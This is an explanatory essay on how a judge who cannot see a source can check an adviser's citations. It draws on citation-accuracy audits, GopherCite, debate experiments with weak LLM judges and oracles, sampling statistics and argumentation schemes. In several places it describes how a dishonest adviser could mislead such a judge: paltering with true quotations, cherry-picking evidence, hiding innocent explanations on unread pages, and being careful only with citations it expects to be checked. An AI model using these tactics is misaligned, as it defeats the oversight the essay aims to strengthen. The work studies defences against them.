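Human authors also cite works that do not support what they write. Medical researchers call this a quotation error, even if the author paraphrased. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of quotation inaccuracy in medicine* (Baethge and Jergas, 2025) found 46 studies of such errors, covering 32,000 quotations or references. An earlier review of 28 studies, *Quotation accuracy in medical journal articles* (Jergas and Baethge, 2015), estimated that 25.4% of quotations contained an error and 11.9% contained a major one.

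That total may be too high. *Accuracy of cited "facts" in medical research articles* reports a lower rate, 14.5%, mainly because it divides the number of errors by the number of quotations examined. Many earlier studies divided by the number of references, which inflated the percentage because an article can cite the same reference for several claims.

Google's 11.0% on trending searches is no worse than these human rates, but its health answers and most of the research agents did considerably worse. The comparison is rough because the human figures come from published articles, which editors and reviewers had some chance to correct, while the AI figures come from first drafts.

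### How far to trust an automated checker

Most of these audits used a model to assess support because reading so many pages by hand would take too long. A judge who cannot see the source could also trust a model to open the cited passage and report whether it supports the claim. The judge would need to know which way the model tends to err.

The classifier in the health audit was too strict. Agnoli and colleagues checked 100 of its verdicts by hand and judged 67 of the statements supported. The classifier had passed 51 of those 67, and 3 of the 33 that people judged unsupported. If *x* is the true share of supported statements, the share it passes should be

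(51/67)*x* + (3/33)(1 − *x*).

Setting this equal to the observed 47.1% gives a corrected figure of *x* ≈ 56.7%. In this sample, 51 of the 54 statements that the classifier passed had support, as did 16 of the 46 that it rejected, so a judge could rely more on its approvals than on its rejections.

Xu and colleagues' checker did better. Two people reviewed 100 of its verdicts and disagreed with two, both too generous. But the model that split the overviews into claims had missed about a sixth of the facts in them, so the checker did not test those facts. A judge who gives a checker a whole paragraph should make sure it has tested the sentence that matters.

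People find some of these judgements hard too. Hirsch and colleagues asked pairs of graduate students to sort 50 sentences by type of error, with a third to settle disagreements. The automated method matched the final human label 76% of the time. *Auditing Google's AI Overviews and Featured Snippets* cites a correlation of only 0.62 between human and model ratings in a similar setting, and its researchers did nearly all the scoring by hand.

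### GopherCite and answers that were supported but false

*Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes* (Menick, Trebacz et al., 2022) describes GopherCite, a DeepMind model trained to answer each question with a short claim and a single quotation from a web page. Software forced the quotation to match the page word for word, so human raters only had to judge whether it supported the claim.

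The raters judged whether each answer was "plausible", meaning a reasonable, on-topic reply, and whether it was "supported", meaning the quotation was enough to convince them that the whole answer was true, without any further information. Asked why strawberries have their seeds on the outside, GopherCite replied that they are the only fruit that has them there, and quoted a page to that effect. The raters marked this answer supported but not plausible because it explains nothing. Asked when the pubs ran dry in a poem, GopherCite gave an exact date but quoted lines that contain no date. The raters marked that answer plausible but not supported.

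Menick and colleagues used over 33,000 rated pairs of answers to train a second model to predict which answer people would prefer. GopherCite could then write up to 64 answers to a question and show the user the one with the highest predicted rating. Its best versions gave a plausible and supported answer to 80% of a set of factual questions and 67% of a set that asked for explanations. Reference answers and evidence chosen by people scored 83.5% on the factual set. When GopherCite declined the roughly 30% of questions with the lowest predicted ratings, its scores rose to about 90% and 80%.

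The rating model received only the quotation GopherCite had chosen, to match what a user would see. It therefore could not penalise a quotation that the next sentence on the page retracts. Menick and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not rule out cherry-picked evidence, and suggest adding an opponent who looks for quotations against the claim.

GopherCite showed a different weakness on TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed to draw out false answers. Raters found 59.3% of its answers plausible and supported, but only 22.2% truthful and informative. When asked what drinking Red Bull gives you, it answered "wings" and quoted an encyclopedia article on the company's slogan. When asked what firemen do to houses containing controversial books, it answered "burn them" and quoted a summary of the novel *Fahrenheit 451*.

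Both answers would have failed a strict application of the "according to" test, because the article attributes the wings to a slogan and the summary describes a fictional fireman. The raters' comments suggest that they knew the answers were untrue, but their instructions had not covered metaphor or fiction. The format also encouraged such answers. Hardly anyone publishes a page saying that Red Bull does not make people grow wings, so GopherCite had nothing to quote for the true answer.

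### True fragments with a missing link

An adviser can mislead a judge with several quotations even if each one fully supports the sentence it is attached to. For example, the adviser might accurately report that the mate told the captain on 1 May that the forward plate was weeping, that the ship sailed two days later, and that its hull was cracked. A reader will naturally conclude that the weeping came from the crack, though none of the statements establishes this. Using true statements to create a false impression is called paltering.

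Language models are prone to infer links that the quoted words do not establish. In *Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel* (November 2026), Hu, He and colleagues showed 14 models sets of truthful social-media posts about six real events. Each set suggested a rumour that the posts did not establish, and the models had to decide whether the posts supported it. Across 1,090 rumours, twelve of the 14 models judged the rumour supported more than 65% of the time. In one case, the posts placed a police officer at the start of the *Charlie Hebdo* attack and later reported his death. A model concluded that he was the first victim, although the posts did not give the order of deaths.

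Second opinions did not help much. When five copies of a model voted, the majority still accepted between 59.6% and 75.0% of the rumours, depending on the group of models. Another model that read the posts and all five reports accepted between 57.7% and 69.5%. The models all read the same posts, so their agreement was not independent evidence.

The 14 models were mostly small or old by late 2026, and stronger ones may be more careful. Some of the rumours had been neither verified nor disproved, so accepting one went beyond the evidence but did not always mean accepting a false claim.

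Hu and colleagues then built a monitor that looked for direct support, meaning a single post that, if accurate, would establish the claim. For example, posts about delays, crowds and stranded passengers may suggest that an airport has closed, but an official closure notice would establish it. The monitor issued a warning when the posts strongly promoted a claim but none directly supported it. With the monitor, four models' accuracy on 158 rumours and 80 true claims rose by between 5.6 and 29.0 percentage points.

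Some of that gain probably came from caution alone. Along with the warnings, the models received a new answer option, "uncertain", which counted as correct for a rumour and incorrect for a true claim. Because two-thirds of the claims were rumours, a model that accepted nothing would have scored 66%. With the monitor, the four models scored between 68.3% and 76.8% in the version with fictional names, and lower in the version with real names.

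The monitor also found direct support for only 38.8% of the true claims. Some of the others may have had support spread across several posts, which it was not designed to recognise. It would miss the support for George Harrison's age, for example, if his date of birth and the album's release date were in separate posts. A judge can handle such cases by asking the adviser to state the missing link as a separate claim, with a citation. If no entry in the file shows that the weeping came from the crack, the adviser has to defend the link as an inference.

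### Whether readers check

Many readers who could open a citation never do. Agnoli and colleagues cite Pew Research Center research to support the point that people rarely check an AI Overview against its sources. Xu and colleagues cite a randomised field experiment in which overviews reduced clicks on ordinary search results by 38% without making users more satisfied.

Yet citations make people trust answers more. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) showed people answers from a commercial chatbot with zero, one or five citations. Some of the citations were relevant and others were random. Participants reported more trust in answers that had citations, even random ones. Those who checked the citations trusted the answers less, perhaps because they were disappointed by what they found, or because people who already doubted an answer were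 more likely to check it.

A few checks can reveal a careless adviser. If 43% of an adviser's cited statements lack support, as the corrected estimate for health overviews implies, a judge who checks three at random has about an 82% chance of finding at least one unsupported statement (1 − 0.567³). At the 11% rate for trending searches, the chance is only about 30%. The choice should be random, or at least unpredictable, because an adviser who knew which citations the judge would check could be careful with only those.

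## Claims of existence, absence and quantity

Some true claims have no supporting passage for an adviser to cite. Menick and colleagues gave two examples in discussing the limits of GopherCite. The first is the claim that no US president was ever an AI researcher, which a writer could support only by listing the occupations of every president. The second is the claim that fewer than 30% of Wikipedia's articles about plants contain the word "foam". Probably no page gives that figure, and quoting a few articles without the word would not establish it.

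Menick and colleagues thought debate could handle the claim about presidents, which would stand if an opponent looked for a counterexample and could not produce one. They thought claims like the one about foam needed stronger procedures, but did not describe any.

### What one quotation can settle

The form of a claim largely determines how much of the ship's file a judge would have to see.

| Claim about the file | What would prove it | What would refute it |
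|---|---|---|
| It mentions a weeping plate somewhere. | One quotation | Reading all 200 pages |
| It never mentions a crack before the ship sailed. | Reading all 200 pages | One quotation |
| Most of the log entries mention the pumps. | Quoting more than half of the entries | Showing that at least half do not mention them |

Logicians call the claim about the plate existential because it asserts that something exists, and the claim about the crack universal because it asserts something about every page. In both cases, the single quotation must still support what it is cited for when read in context.

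Computer scientists draw a similar distinction between two classes of yes-or-no questions. A question belongs to the class NP if every "yes" has a short proof that a computer can check quickly, even if the proof is hard to find. One example is whether a host can seat 500 guests at ten tables without putting two enemies at the same table, since a seating plan that works proves that the answer is yes. A question belongs to co-NP if every "no" has such a proof. An example is whether every possible plan puts enemies together, since one plan that keeps them apart proves that the answer is no. Nobody has found a kind of short proof that works whenever no such plan exists, or shown that there isn't one.

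A judge can confirm that a file contains something by reading the one passage where it appears. Confirming that the file does not contain it is harder, because a judge who knows nothing about an unread page cannot rule out a counterexample there. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) builds part of its theory of debate on this asymmetry, with each side pointing to the one place that proves its case.

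Many sentences contain an absence claim that is easy to overlook. "The mate first reported the weeping on 1 May" means that the mate reported it that day and had not reported it before. The adviser can quote a passage only for the first part. Words and phrases such as "only", "never replied" and "unanimous" also introduce absence claims. A citation at the end of such a sentence supports only the part the adviser can quote, so the judge should ask the adviser to split the sentence in two.

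The absence of particular words is much easier to check. A quotation tool can search the whole file for "crack", and if it finds nothing, the word is not in the searchable text. But the judge usually cares about the damage, which the file could describe as a split or a fracture. The logbook could also be a photograph that the tool cannot search.

### Reading pages at random

Suppose one of the 200 pages holds a counterexample and the judge reads 30 pages chosen at random. The chance of finding it is 30/200, or 15%. With three lookups the chance is 1.5%, and to reach 95% the judge would have to read 190 pages. If an opponent who knows the page names it, the judge needs only one lookup. Random reading works better when there are more counterexamples. If ten pages each held a counterexample, 30 random pages would include at least one of them 81% of the time.

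A judge who finds nothing in 30 pages has still learned something. If a share *p* of the pages held a counterexample, a random sample of *n* pages would miss them all with a probability of about

(1 − *p*)ⁿ.

Setting this probability to 5% and solving for *p* gives roughly 3/*n*, which statisticians call the rule of three. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends the rule to surgeons who have not yet seen a particular complication. If none of *n* patients has had the complication, the upper 95% limit on the risk is 3/*n*, provided *n* is above 30. A clean sample of 30 pages is at the edge of that range and gives a limit of 10%, or 20 pages. An exact calculation, which accounts for the judge having already read a good part of the file, gives a limit of 17 pages.

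The rule gives an upper limit on how common counterexamples are, which is useful for surgical complications, but it does not show that there are none. A single entry in which the captain inspects the crack would refute the claim that he never knew about it, and that entry might take up one page of a 200-page file, or 0.5%. Lowering the limit to 0.5% would require a sample of 600 pages, which is more than the file contains.

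The rule also holds only if the pages were chosen at random and the judge would recognise a counterexample on reading it. It applies only to what is in the file, not to letters that somebody removed. It also doesn't mean there is a 95% chance that the true share is below 10%, because that chance depends on how common the judge had reason to think counterexamples were before looking. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that using the upper limit out of caution can backfire in later calculations. A judge who found no incriminating pages but used 10% as an estimate would be assuming that the file contains 20 of them.

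### Claims about most of the file

Sampling works much better for claims about quantity. Suppose the ship's log has 300 entries and an adviser claims that most of them mention the pumps. Ten quotations chosen by the adviser prove little, because those could be the only ten. If the judge draws 30 entries at random and 24 mention the pumps, the estimate is 80%, with a margin of error of about 14 percentage points, so the claim is very probably true. If only 17 do, the estimate is 57%, with a margin of 18 points, and the judge cannot tell whether the claim is true. The margin depends mainly on how many entries the judge reads, so a log ten times as long would require reading hardly any more of them, whereas searching for one damning page gets harder in proportion to the length of the file.

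The adviser can make the claim easier to check by submitting a tally that lists every entry with its page number and a "yes" or "no" for the pumps. Software can count the yeses and, if the log numbers its entries, confirm that none is missing. If the tally has 180 yeses, at least 30 of them must be wrong for the claim to be false. With that many errors, a random sample of 30 yeses would all be correct less than 0.5% of the time. A sample of 30 with no errors is therefore strong evidence for the claim, although a sample of that size could be very weak evidence for a claim of absence. Three lookups would be too few, since a tally with 30 wrong yeses would pass them 58% of the time.

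A judge has good reason to ask for a tally instead of a total, because language models have been poor at counting over long texts. *Oolong* (Bertsch, Pratapa and colleagues, 2025) tested this with collections of short texts that models had to classify and count, and with transcripts of Dungeons & Dragons games for which fans had recorded every dice roll and spell by hand. Most models scored below 50% on inputs of 128,000 tokens (around 100,000 words). Giving four models the correct category for each short text raised their scores by only 0.8 to 10.9 points, so they had more trouble finding and adding up the items than classifying them.

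Bertsch and colleagues note that a system could instead have a model label each short text separately and have ordinary software count the labels. A judge could spot-check the resulting tally. This would be harder with the game transcripts, where players may discuss one spell for many turns or revise an event later. The models tested are no longer the strongest, but in October 2026 *Trained Agentic Context Management* still described the short-text half of the test as one that leading models had not saturated.

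### When a missing record is evidence

Even if a judge has established that the file never mentions a crack, the judge still has to decide whether the captain knew about one. The captain's defender may argue that if he had known, somebody would have written it down, and nobody did. Philosophers call this an argument from ignorance. Walton (1995), in *Arguments from Ignorance*, treats it as reasonable in some everyday settings and fallacious in others, and his case studies include the Salem witchcraft trials.

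Hinton (2018), in *On Arguments from Ignorance*, reduces the argument from ignorance to two premises: there is no reliable evidence for the claim, and it would be reasonable to expect such evidence if the claim were true. Hinton thinks that most disputes will be about the second premise. He also distinguishes this reasoning from precaution. Someone who does not know whether a gun is loaded should treat it as loaded, but has no reason to believe that it is. Similarly, a harbour master who finds no record of a proper inspection might hold the ship in port without concluding that its hull is cracked.

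A calculation shows how the premises combine. Let *r* be the chance that the file would record the captain's knowledge if he had it, and *s* the chance that a search would find that record. If he knew, the search finds nothing with probability 1 − *rs*. Assume that it would certainly find nothing if he did not know. If the judge starts at even odds and puts *r* at 0.6 and *s* at 0.9, an empty search lowers the probability that he knew from 50% to about 32%. Even a perfect search would lower it only to 29%, since the record might never have existed. *r* could well be lower than 0.6, because a captain who knowingly sailed with a cracked hull would have had a motive to keep the crack out of the log.

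Cummings (2013), in *Public health reasoning*, sets out similar conditions. The body of knowledge must be complete enough to count as closed, and someone must have searched it exhaustively. Her example is a 1987 study that concluded, after 15 years of investigation in France and a review of the world literature, that scrapie, a brain disease of sheep, does not infect people. British scientists then used scrapie to assess the danger of BSE, or "mad cow disease", which did later infect people. The absence of human cases was good evidence about scrapie, but applying it to a disease of cattle required a further assumption that no search of the scrapie literature could check.

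Absence is easiest to establish when the source contains a complete list. Hinton gives the example of a list of all World Cup winners, which shows that Poland has never won. He does not count this as an argument from ignorance, because no relevant information is missing. If the list is also sorted, the judge need not read all of it. When "Harris" comes directly before "Hughes" in an alphabetical crew list, one lookup shows that nobody on it is called Hill.

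### Search logs

"I searched the file and found nothing" gives the judge nothing to check. Medical researchers who carry out systematic reviews, which aim to find every study on a question, face the same difficulty. They write a protocol before they start, fixing the question, the databases, the search terms and the rules for excluding studies. Afterwards they report how many records they found and excluded, and why, so that others can repeat the search. An adviser could submit a similar log for the ship's file:

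- **Scope:** all 200 pages except 61 to 64, which are illegible
- **Terms:** "crack", "leak", "weep", "split", "fracture"
- **Results:** 14 passages, with page numbers
- **Excluded:** 13 passages, of which nine concern crockery or cargo and four date from after the sailing

The judge can have a tool repeat the search to check whether it returns the same 14 passages, then open one or two of the 13 exclusions at random. The judge may notice from the log alone that "seep" is missing from the search terms. An adviser who knew of an awkward entry about seepage could have left the word out on purpose, which is a reason to let the judge or an opponent add terms before the search.

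An empty result also means little unless the search would have found the item had it been there. *Inference About Absence as a Window Into the Mental Self-Model* (Mazor, 2025) describes a shopper who cannot smell any durians, a pungent fruit, and sniffs a mandarin to check for a blocked nose. The judge can similarly search for "weeping", which should return the mate's entry. If it does not, the tool probably cannot read the log.

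The scope line, which states what a list covers, can determine whether an item's absence from the list justifies a "no". *When Absence Is Evidence* (Min, Edemacu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models can recognize when it does. One question asked whether any paper at a conference had a certain phrase in its title, and the models saw a set of titles that didn't contain it. The right answer was "no" if the titles came from the official index of the whole conference. If they were the top 20 search results, or the complete index of the main track alone, the right answer was that the titles were not enough to tell.

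The three models tested were all small. Without special instructions, they wrongly answered "no" in 37% to 76% of the cases where the evidence did not cover the question. They did worst when they had to infer from the type of source that a list was incomplete, and got at most 28% of those cases right in the main tests. Explicit rules combined with step-by-step reasoning improved their overall accuracy.

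Min and colleagues also had the models write down what the question covered, what the evidence covered and whether the evidence was enough. When the verdict was wrong, the first mistake was most often in the description of what the evidence covered. A judge who has a lookup left could therefore use it to check that the search included the yard bills.

A good log helps the judge estimate *s*, the chance that the search would have found a record. It does not help with *r*, the chance that the mate would have written the fact down, because even a complete search cannot show that.

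### When a few checks made judges worse

In a 2026 experiment with language models, one or two checks were not always better than none. The experimenter had Claude Opus 4.6 write page-length descriptions of three invented continents and collected 106 questions about them, each with a correct answer and a plausible wrong one. One question was whether a blockade had strengthened or weakened a country's economy relative to its rival's. Answering it required combining several facts, such as iron output and lost tolls.

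Two copies of Llama 3.3 70B, a model from Meta, saw the description and argued for opposite answers over three rounds. The judge, which did not see the description, was either another copy of the same model or the much smaller Llama 3 8B. It could query an oracle, another copy of the 70B model that did see the description. Each query had to ask whether the description supported a particular assertion, and the oracle could answer "yes", "no" or "not addressed". Each question produced three debates, for a total of 318. Both judges decided all of them at each query limit from zero to five, and the larger judge also decided 39 debates with 20 queries.

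| Queries allowed | Wrong side won, larger judge | Wrong side won, smaller judge |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.9% | 18.6% |
| 1 | 8.8% | 21.4% |
| 2 | 9.4% | 26.1% |
| 5 | 5.3% | 23.0% |
| 20 | 0.0% | not tested |

The experimenter read the debates that a judge had decided correctly without queries but wrongly with them, and found two main causes. One, which accounted for about 60% of the larger judge's new errors, was that the oracle answered "no" when the judge asked about something true, or nearly true, that the honest side had said. For example, a judge asked whether one party had paid a penalty "without dispute". The text recorded the payment but did not mention whether there was a dispute, so the oracle should have answered "not addressed". Instead, it treated the missing information as a denial, much as the models did in Min and colleagues' tests.

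The other cause accounted for about 80% of the smaller judge's new errors. The judge asked the oracle about a true but irrelevant statement from the dishonest side, and when the oracle confirmed it, the judge concluded that this side was right. A judge in the ship's case would make the same mistake if it asked whether the surveyor had certified the hull as sound and decided for the captain because the answer was "yes". A more useful question would be whether anyone had entered the forward hold that day.

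The larger judge's rise from 6 wrong verdicts to 30 is too big to attribute to chance. The smaller judge's rise with one query could easily be chance. By the rule of three, the perfect score with 20 queries, no errors in 39 debates, is compatible with an error rate of almost 8%, so it does not show that 20 queries are better than five or none.

Queries also had little room to help the larger judge, which was right 98% of the time without them. The wrong answers were probably easy to recognise from the arguments alone, whereas human judges of the hidden stories usually began near even odds. The oracle's mistakes also caused much of the damage, so the result partly reflects a bad oracle. A proposal on Manifund, a website for funding projects, would repeat the experiment with a better oracle and stronger models. The proposal acknowledges that the two failures may turn out to be artifacts of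 the original design.

*Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* (2026) found a similar effect with a different kind of check. It gave ten AI judges identical evidence on 293 claims and added a validation step that could turn a judge's verdict into an abstention. With this step, seven of the judges gave fewer correct verdicts overall, and the worst affected lost 15. Two judges improved, by at most four verdicts.

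## Argumentation schemes and their critical questions

A judge who is limited to a few questions or lookups has to choose them well. Argumentation theorists have compiled lists of questions that could help, each list for one common kind of argument.

An argumentation scheme is a template for a common kind of argument. It gives the premises people usually rely on and the conclusion they draw, with letters in place of particular people and claims. The standard collection is *Argumentation Schemes*, a 2008 book by Walton, Reed and Macagno. It contains 96 schemes according to *Argument Schemes and Argument Mining*, though the number depends on how one counts the subtypes.

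Most of the schemes describe defeasible inferences, which are reasonable on present evidence, though more evidence can overturn them. *Using Argument Schemes As A Method Of Informal Logic* (2010) quotes Walton, who explains that someone who accepts the premises has a good reason to accept the conclusion, but should not do so uncritically. Each scheme therefore comes with critical questions about the ways that kind of argument can fail.

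### The argument from expert opinion

Gordon, Prakken and Walton (2007), in *The Carneades Model of Argument and Burden of Proof*, give the scheme for expert opinion in roughly this form:

- **Major premise:** E is an expert in a subject that includes claim A.
- **Minor premise:** E asserts that A is true.
- **Conclusion:** It is plausible that A is true.

Six critical questions go with it:

1. **Expertise:** How credible is E as an expert?
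2. **Field:** Is E an expert in the field that A belongs to?
3. **Opinion:** Does what E said imply A?
4. **Trustworthiness:** Is E reliable?
5. **Consistency:** Does A agree with what other experts say?
6. **Backup evidence:** Does A rest on evidence?

The expertise and trustworthiness questions look alike, but a highly competent surveyor may still sign whatever the owner wants.

### Five other schemes

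Advisers arguing about the ship could also use these schemes:

- **Witness testimony:** Someone in a position to know whether a thing is true says that it is, so it probably is. The mate was on board on 1 May, and he writes that he told the captain about the plate.
- **Sign:** One thing usually indicates another, so where the first appears, the second is probably present. Moisture on a plate can be a sign of a crack.
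- **Analogy:** Two cases are alike, and something is true in one of them, so it is probably true in the other. If the captain had once sailed with damage he knew about, an adviser could argue that he did so again.
- **Cause to effect:** One kind of event generally brings about another, and the first has happened, so the second probably has too. Cracked hulls let in water, so the forward hold was probably taking on water before the ship sailed.
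- **Classification under a word:** A thing has some property, and whatever has that property counts as an X. A plate that lets in moisture counts as damaged, so the mate was reporting damage.

### What each question costs the judge

The table below sorts the standard questions, in shortened form, by the minimum a judge would normally need to answer them. The sorting applies when the advisers have quoted the passages they rely on and given each passage's location, and a tool has verified the quotations.

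| Scheme | The transcript is enough | One lookup | The whole source or outside knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert opinion | Does what the expert said imply the claim? | Is this the expert's field? What evidence does the expert give? | How competent is the expert? Is the expert reliable? Do other experts agree? |
| Witness testimony | Did the witness say it? Is it plausible on its face? | Was the witness in a position to know? Does the statement contradict itself? | Is the witness honest and unbiased? Does the account fit the known facts? Do other witnesses agree? |
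| Sign | None | None | How reliable is the sign? Could something else explain it better? |
| Analogy | Are the cases alike in a respect that matters? | Is the thing true in the first case? | Are there important differences? Is there a similar case that went the other way? |
| Cause to effect | None | Does the evidence cited for the causal rule support it? | How strong is the rule? Did anything interfere? |
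| Classification under a word | Does the argument stretch the word? | Does the thing have the property? | None |

Of the 24 questions, the judge can answer five from the transcript and seven more with one lookup each. The other 12 require the whole source or knowledge from outside it. Someone else might sort a few differently. For example, a judge needs only ordinary English to tell whether an argument stretches the word "damaged", but would need knowledge of the trade if the word were a technical term.

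The five transcript questions are mostly about what words mean and what follows from them. The seven lookup questions are about a particular fact in a place the judge can find. Nine of the remaining 12 are about whether something exists that would undermine the argument, such as a second expert who disagrees, a bias, or a better explanation. As with other claims of absence, an opponent who has read the file can reduce any of these nine to a single lookup by naming the page where it appears.

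An opponent with the file may not be able to help with the other three, which are about how competent the expert is, how reliable the sign is, and how strong the causal rule is. Even a judge who read all 200 pages about the ship would probably not learn how often a weeping plate is cracked.

The argument from sign looks especially hard to check, because the judge can't easily answer either of its critical questions. The case against the captain depends mostly on this argument. Here the judge is lucky, because the mate offers another explanation, the heat, in the same sentence as the sign, so the judge can find it with one lookup. An adviser with a weak case has some reason to prefer signs whose innocent explanations are on other pages, or in no document at all.

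### The surveyor's certificate, question by question

The hull was cracked, so the certificate cannot prove that it was sound. The captain's defender can still use the certificate to argue that the hull had no crack that an examination would have revealed, because a surveyor examined it the day before the ship sailed and found nothing. In the scheme, E is the surveyor and A is the claim that the hull had no such crack.

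The opinion question is one of the two most useful, and the judge needs only the quoted words to find a gap with it. "Hull examined and found sound" does not specify which parts of the hull the surveyor examined, or from which side. It implies A only if the examination covered the forward plate.

To answer the field question, the judge could check the certificate's heading or signature, which may show whether the signer surveys hulls or something else, such as cargo. Most people who sign hull certificates presumably do survey hulls, so this is probably not worth one of the judge's three lookups. The same page might list the surveyor's qualifications, but a judge who doesn't know how much expertise those qualifications show still couldn't answer the expertise question.

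Trustworthiness is harder to check. If the owner was paying the surveyor and wanted the ship to leave on time, the surveyor had a reason to be quick. A letter pressing him to hurry could be anywhere in the file, and a conversation on the quay would have left no record. Consistency is also hard to check, because a second survey could be anywhere in the file. The log does not settle whether the survey is consistent with other evidence, since the mate is not a surveyor and reported only moisture, which is compatible with a sound hull.

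The backup-evidence question is the other useful one. The certificate's only evidence is the word "examined", so the judge should ask how the surveyor examined the forward plate. This leads to the yard invoice, which records that nobody entered the forward hold. The invoice is an undercutting defeater, meaning it weakens the link between the surveyor's word and the conclusion without showing that the conclusion is false.

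A judge who has never heard of the invoice can still find it this way. Asking how the surveyor examined the plate gives the judge a reason to request every record of work on the ship on 2 May, and a tool could search the file for that date. The search would also test an adviser's claim that no such records exist.

The judge still does not know whether the surveyor looked at the forward plate from outside, so the certificate is weak evidence about it. Even a careful survey would not show whether the captain had learned of the crack in some other way, for example by following up the mate's remark.

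### Who has to answer

Suppose the judge asks whether the surveyor was reliable and nobody replies. Godden and Walton (2007) describe a standard view on which asking a critical question defeats the initial presumption in favour of the conclusion. The adviser who used the argument must then answer the question, or the argument fails. Gordon and colleagues call this the shifting burden theory. They contrast it with the backup evidence theory, on which a question has no effect until the person asking it offers evidence.

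Either theory would cause trouble here if it applied to every question. If asking were enough, an opponent could defeat any sound argument without effort. In the debates that Michael and colleagues ran, a turn was 750 characters long, which is enough to ask all six questions about an expert but not to answer them properly. If every question needed supporting evidence, a judge without the source could hardly ever raise one.

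In the Carneades model, Gordon and colleagues treat critical questions as extra premises and divide the premises into three kinds.

| Kind of premise | Before anyone questions it | After someone questions it | In the argument from expert opinion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary premise | The adviser must support it | The adviser must support it | E is an expert in the field; E asserts A |
| Assumption | It holds without support | The adviser must support it | E is a credible expert; A rests on evidence |
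| Exception | The argument stands unless someone shows that the exception applies | The same | E is unreliable; other experts disagree |

Gordon and colleagues treat unreliability as an exception because producing one instance of unreliable behaviour is easier than proving that there has never been any. Their general principle is to place the burden on whoever has better access to the evidence.

Dutch civil law provides an example of an ordinary premise. A plaintiff who claims to have a contract must give evidence of an offer and an acceptance, even if the defendant does not reply. Once the plaintiff has done so, the court must accept any factual claim that the defendant leaves unchallenged. A judge who cannot see the source could similarly require a verified quotation for every ordinary premise, whether or not anyone disputes it.

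The division works well in a debate. Both advisers have the file, so the judge can set aside a possible exception until the opponent quotes something to support it. But the opponent may have overlooked the yard invoice, so silence does not prove that no exception applies.

In a consultancy, only the adviser has read the file. If the judge waits for someone else to show that an exception applies, nobody will, and a rule meant to be fair to advisers will protect those who mislead. The principle about access therefore favours moving the burden of proof to the adviser. The judge should treat exceptions as assumptions and ask the adviser about each one that matters. The adviser cannot easily prove that no other surveyor disagreed, but can submit a log of searches for a tool to repeat.

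If nothing in the file bears on the surveyor's reputation, neither adviser can show whether he was reliable. A burden-of-proof rule still determines which side loses the point, but it gives the judge no more information about the surveyor.

The judge may also have to decide what happens when the evidence is evenly balanced. Gordon and colleagues use a murder trial in which the defendant pleads self-defence. One witness testifies that the victim attacked with a knife, and another that the defendant had time to run away. If the two are equally convincing, the plea succeeds in a criminal court, where the prosecution must persuade the jury that it was not self-defence, but it would fail in a civil court, where the defendant must do the persuading. A judge who reports a probability, as in the hidden-story experiments, can avoid this problem by staying near 50%. A judge who must answer yes or no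 about the captain needs to settle in advance which side has to persuade.

Carneades models a dispute between two sides. In later work, described in *A Formal Model Of Legal Proofs Standard And Burdens* (2010), an argument can be required to satisfy a neutral third party instead of one of the sides. The third party's role is closer to that of a judge who listens to two advisers.

### Objections to using the lists

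Schemes overlap. *Walton's Argumentation Schemes For Presumptive Reasoning* (1998), a critique of Walton's earlier catalogue, points out that his argument from sign looks like causal reasoning, yet he lists argument from cause to effect separately. An adviser who infers a crack from moisture could be arguing from a sign or reasoning from an effect back to its cause.

This matters to a judge only if the two labels lead to different questions, and here both lead to asking what else could have made the plate wet. When the questions do differ, having two labels that fit can help. The surveyor is an expert on hulls, but he is also a witness to what he did on 2 May. One question for witnesses is whether he was in a position to know the state of the forward plate, which leads to the forward hold more directly than any of the six questions about experts. A judge who is unsure of the label can use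 both lists, though this means asking more questions.

People who label arguments do not always agree on the scheme, and software has made mistakes too. Product on Purpose's *Argumentation Schemes with Critical Questions*, a guide to applying the schemes, cites a 2011 test in which a program told the five most common ones apart with 63% to 91% accuracy. Current models may well do better. The guide warns that someone with the wrong label will confidently ask about the wrong weaknesses, and it recommends also naming the second most likely scheme. In a debate, the opponent can dispute the label, but a consultant has no opponent and could present a weak inference from a sign as the testimony of a reliable witness. The judge should therefore choose the label without relying on the consultant's description.

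The lists may also be incomplete. *Critical Questions Generation* (Calvo Figueras and Agerri, 2024) compared the questions in the theoretical lists with questions written by language models and found that the lists did not cover every valid question. Many of the models' questions were about evidence, consequences and definitions. In the ship example, none of the six questions about experts is directly about whether the surveyor later withdrew his certificate. It is reasonable to use the list as a minimum and add to it, but a judge who has gone through all six questions should not conclude that nothing else can be wrong.

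The most serious difficulty for a judge without the source is that a fluent answer can satisfy a question without being true. Asked whether the survey was thorough, an adviser could reply that an experienced professional examined the hull the day before departure and was satisfied with its condition. This is relevant and reassuring but adds almost nothing to the five words on the certificate, and the adviser could have written it whether or not the surveyor inspected the forward plate.

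Critical questions are therefore useful mainly for finding out what to check. An answer should count for little unless it gives the judge something to test, such as a quotation, a page to inspect or a search to repeat. For example, "The surveyor inspected the forward plate from the dock, as his notes on page 84 record" should count for more than "The survey was thorough", even before the judge opens page 84, because an adviser who invented it would risk being caught.

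### Systems that write critical questions

Researchers have tested whether language models can write good critical questions since at least 2024, when *Critical Questions Generation* reported that models of the time struggled with the task. *Overview of the Critical Questions Generation Shared Task* (Calvo Figueras, Bengoetxea and colleagues, 2025) describes a contest in which 13 teams built systems for the same task. Each system read a short contribution to a debate and wrote three questions about it. A question counted as useful if its answer could challenge an argument in the text.

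Journalists who specialise in detecting misinformation had labelled a set of reference questions. Software gave each new question the label of the most similar reference question, and the organisers labelled any without a close match by hand. In one text, a speaker argued that a form of capitalism had not produced "sufficient surpluses". Asking how one would measure a sufficient surplus counted as useful. Asking how the speaker defined "the developed world" counted as valid but unhelpful, and asking whether the argument supported socialist policies counted as invalid.

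In the winning system's output, 69 of 102 questions were useful (67.6%). The runner-up had 64 and the better of the organisers' two simple baselines had 54. The five-question gap between first and second place could easily be chance. The models also date from early 2025, and current ones would probably score higher.

Schemes helped some teams, and three of the top four used them. Others saw no improvement, and one found that schemes made the questions rigid and formulaic. *ELLIS Alicante at CQs-Gen 2025* (Favero, Frases and colleagues, 2025) explains how the winners dealt with this. One model wrote eight questions, four with the relevant schemes in its instructions and four without, and a second model picked the best three. In an earlier test with small open models and slightly more candidate questions, 62.4% of the chosen questions were useful when the system mixed the two kinds, compared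 with 57.7% without schemes and 56.5% with schemes alone.

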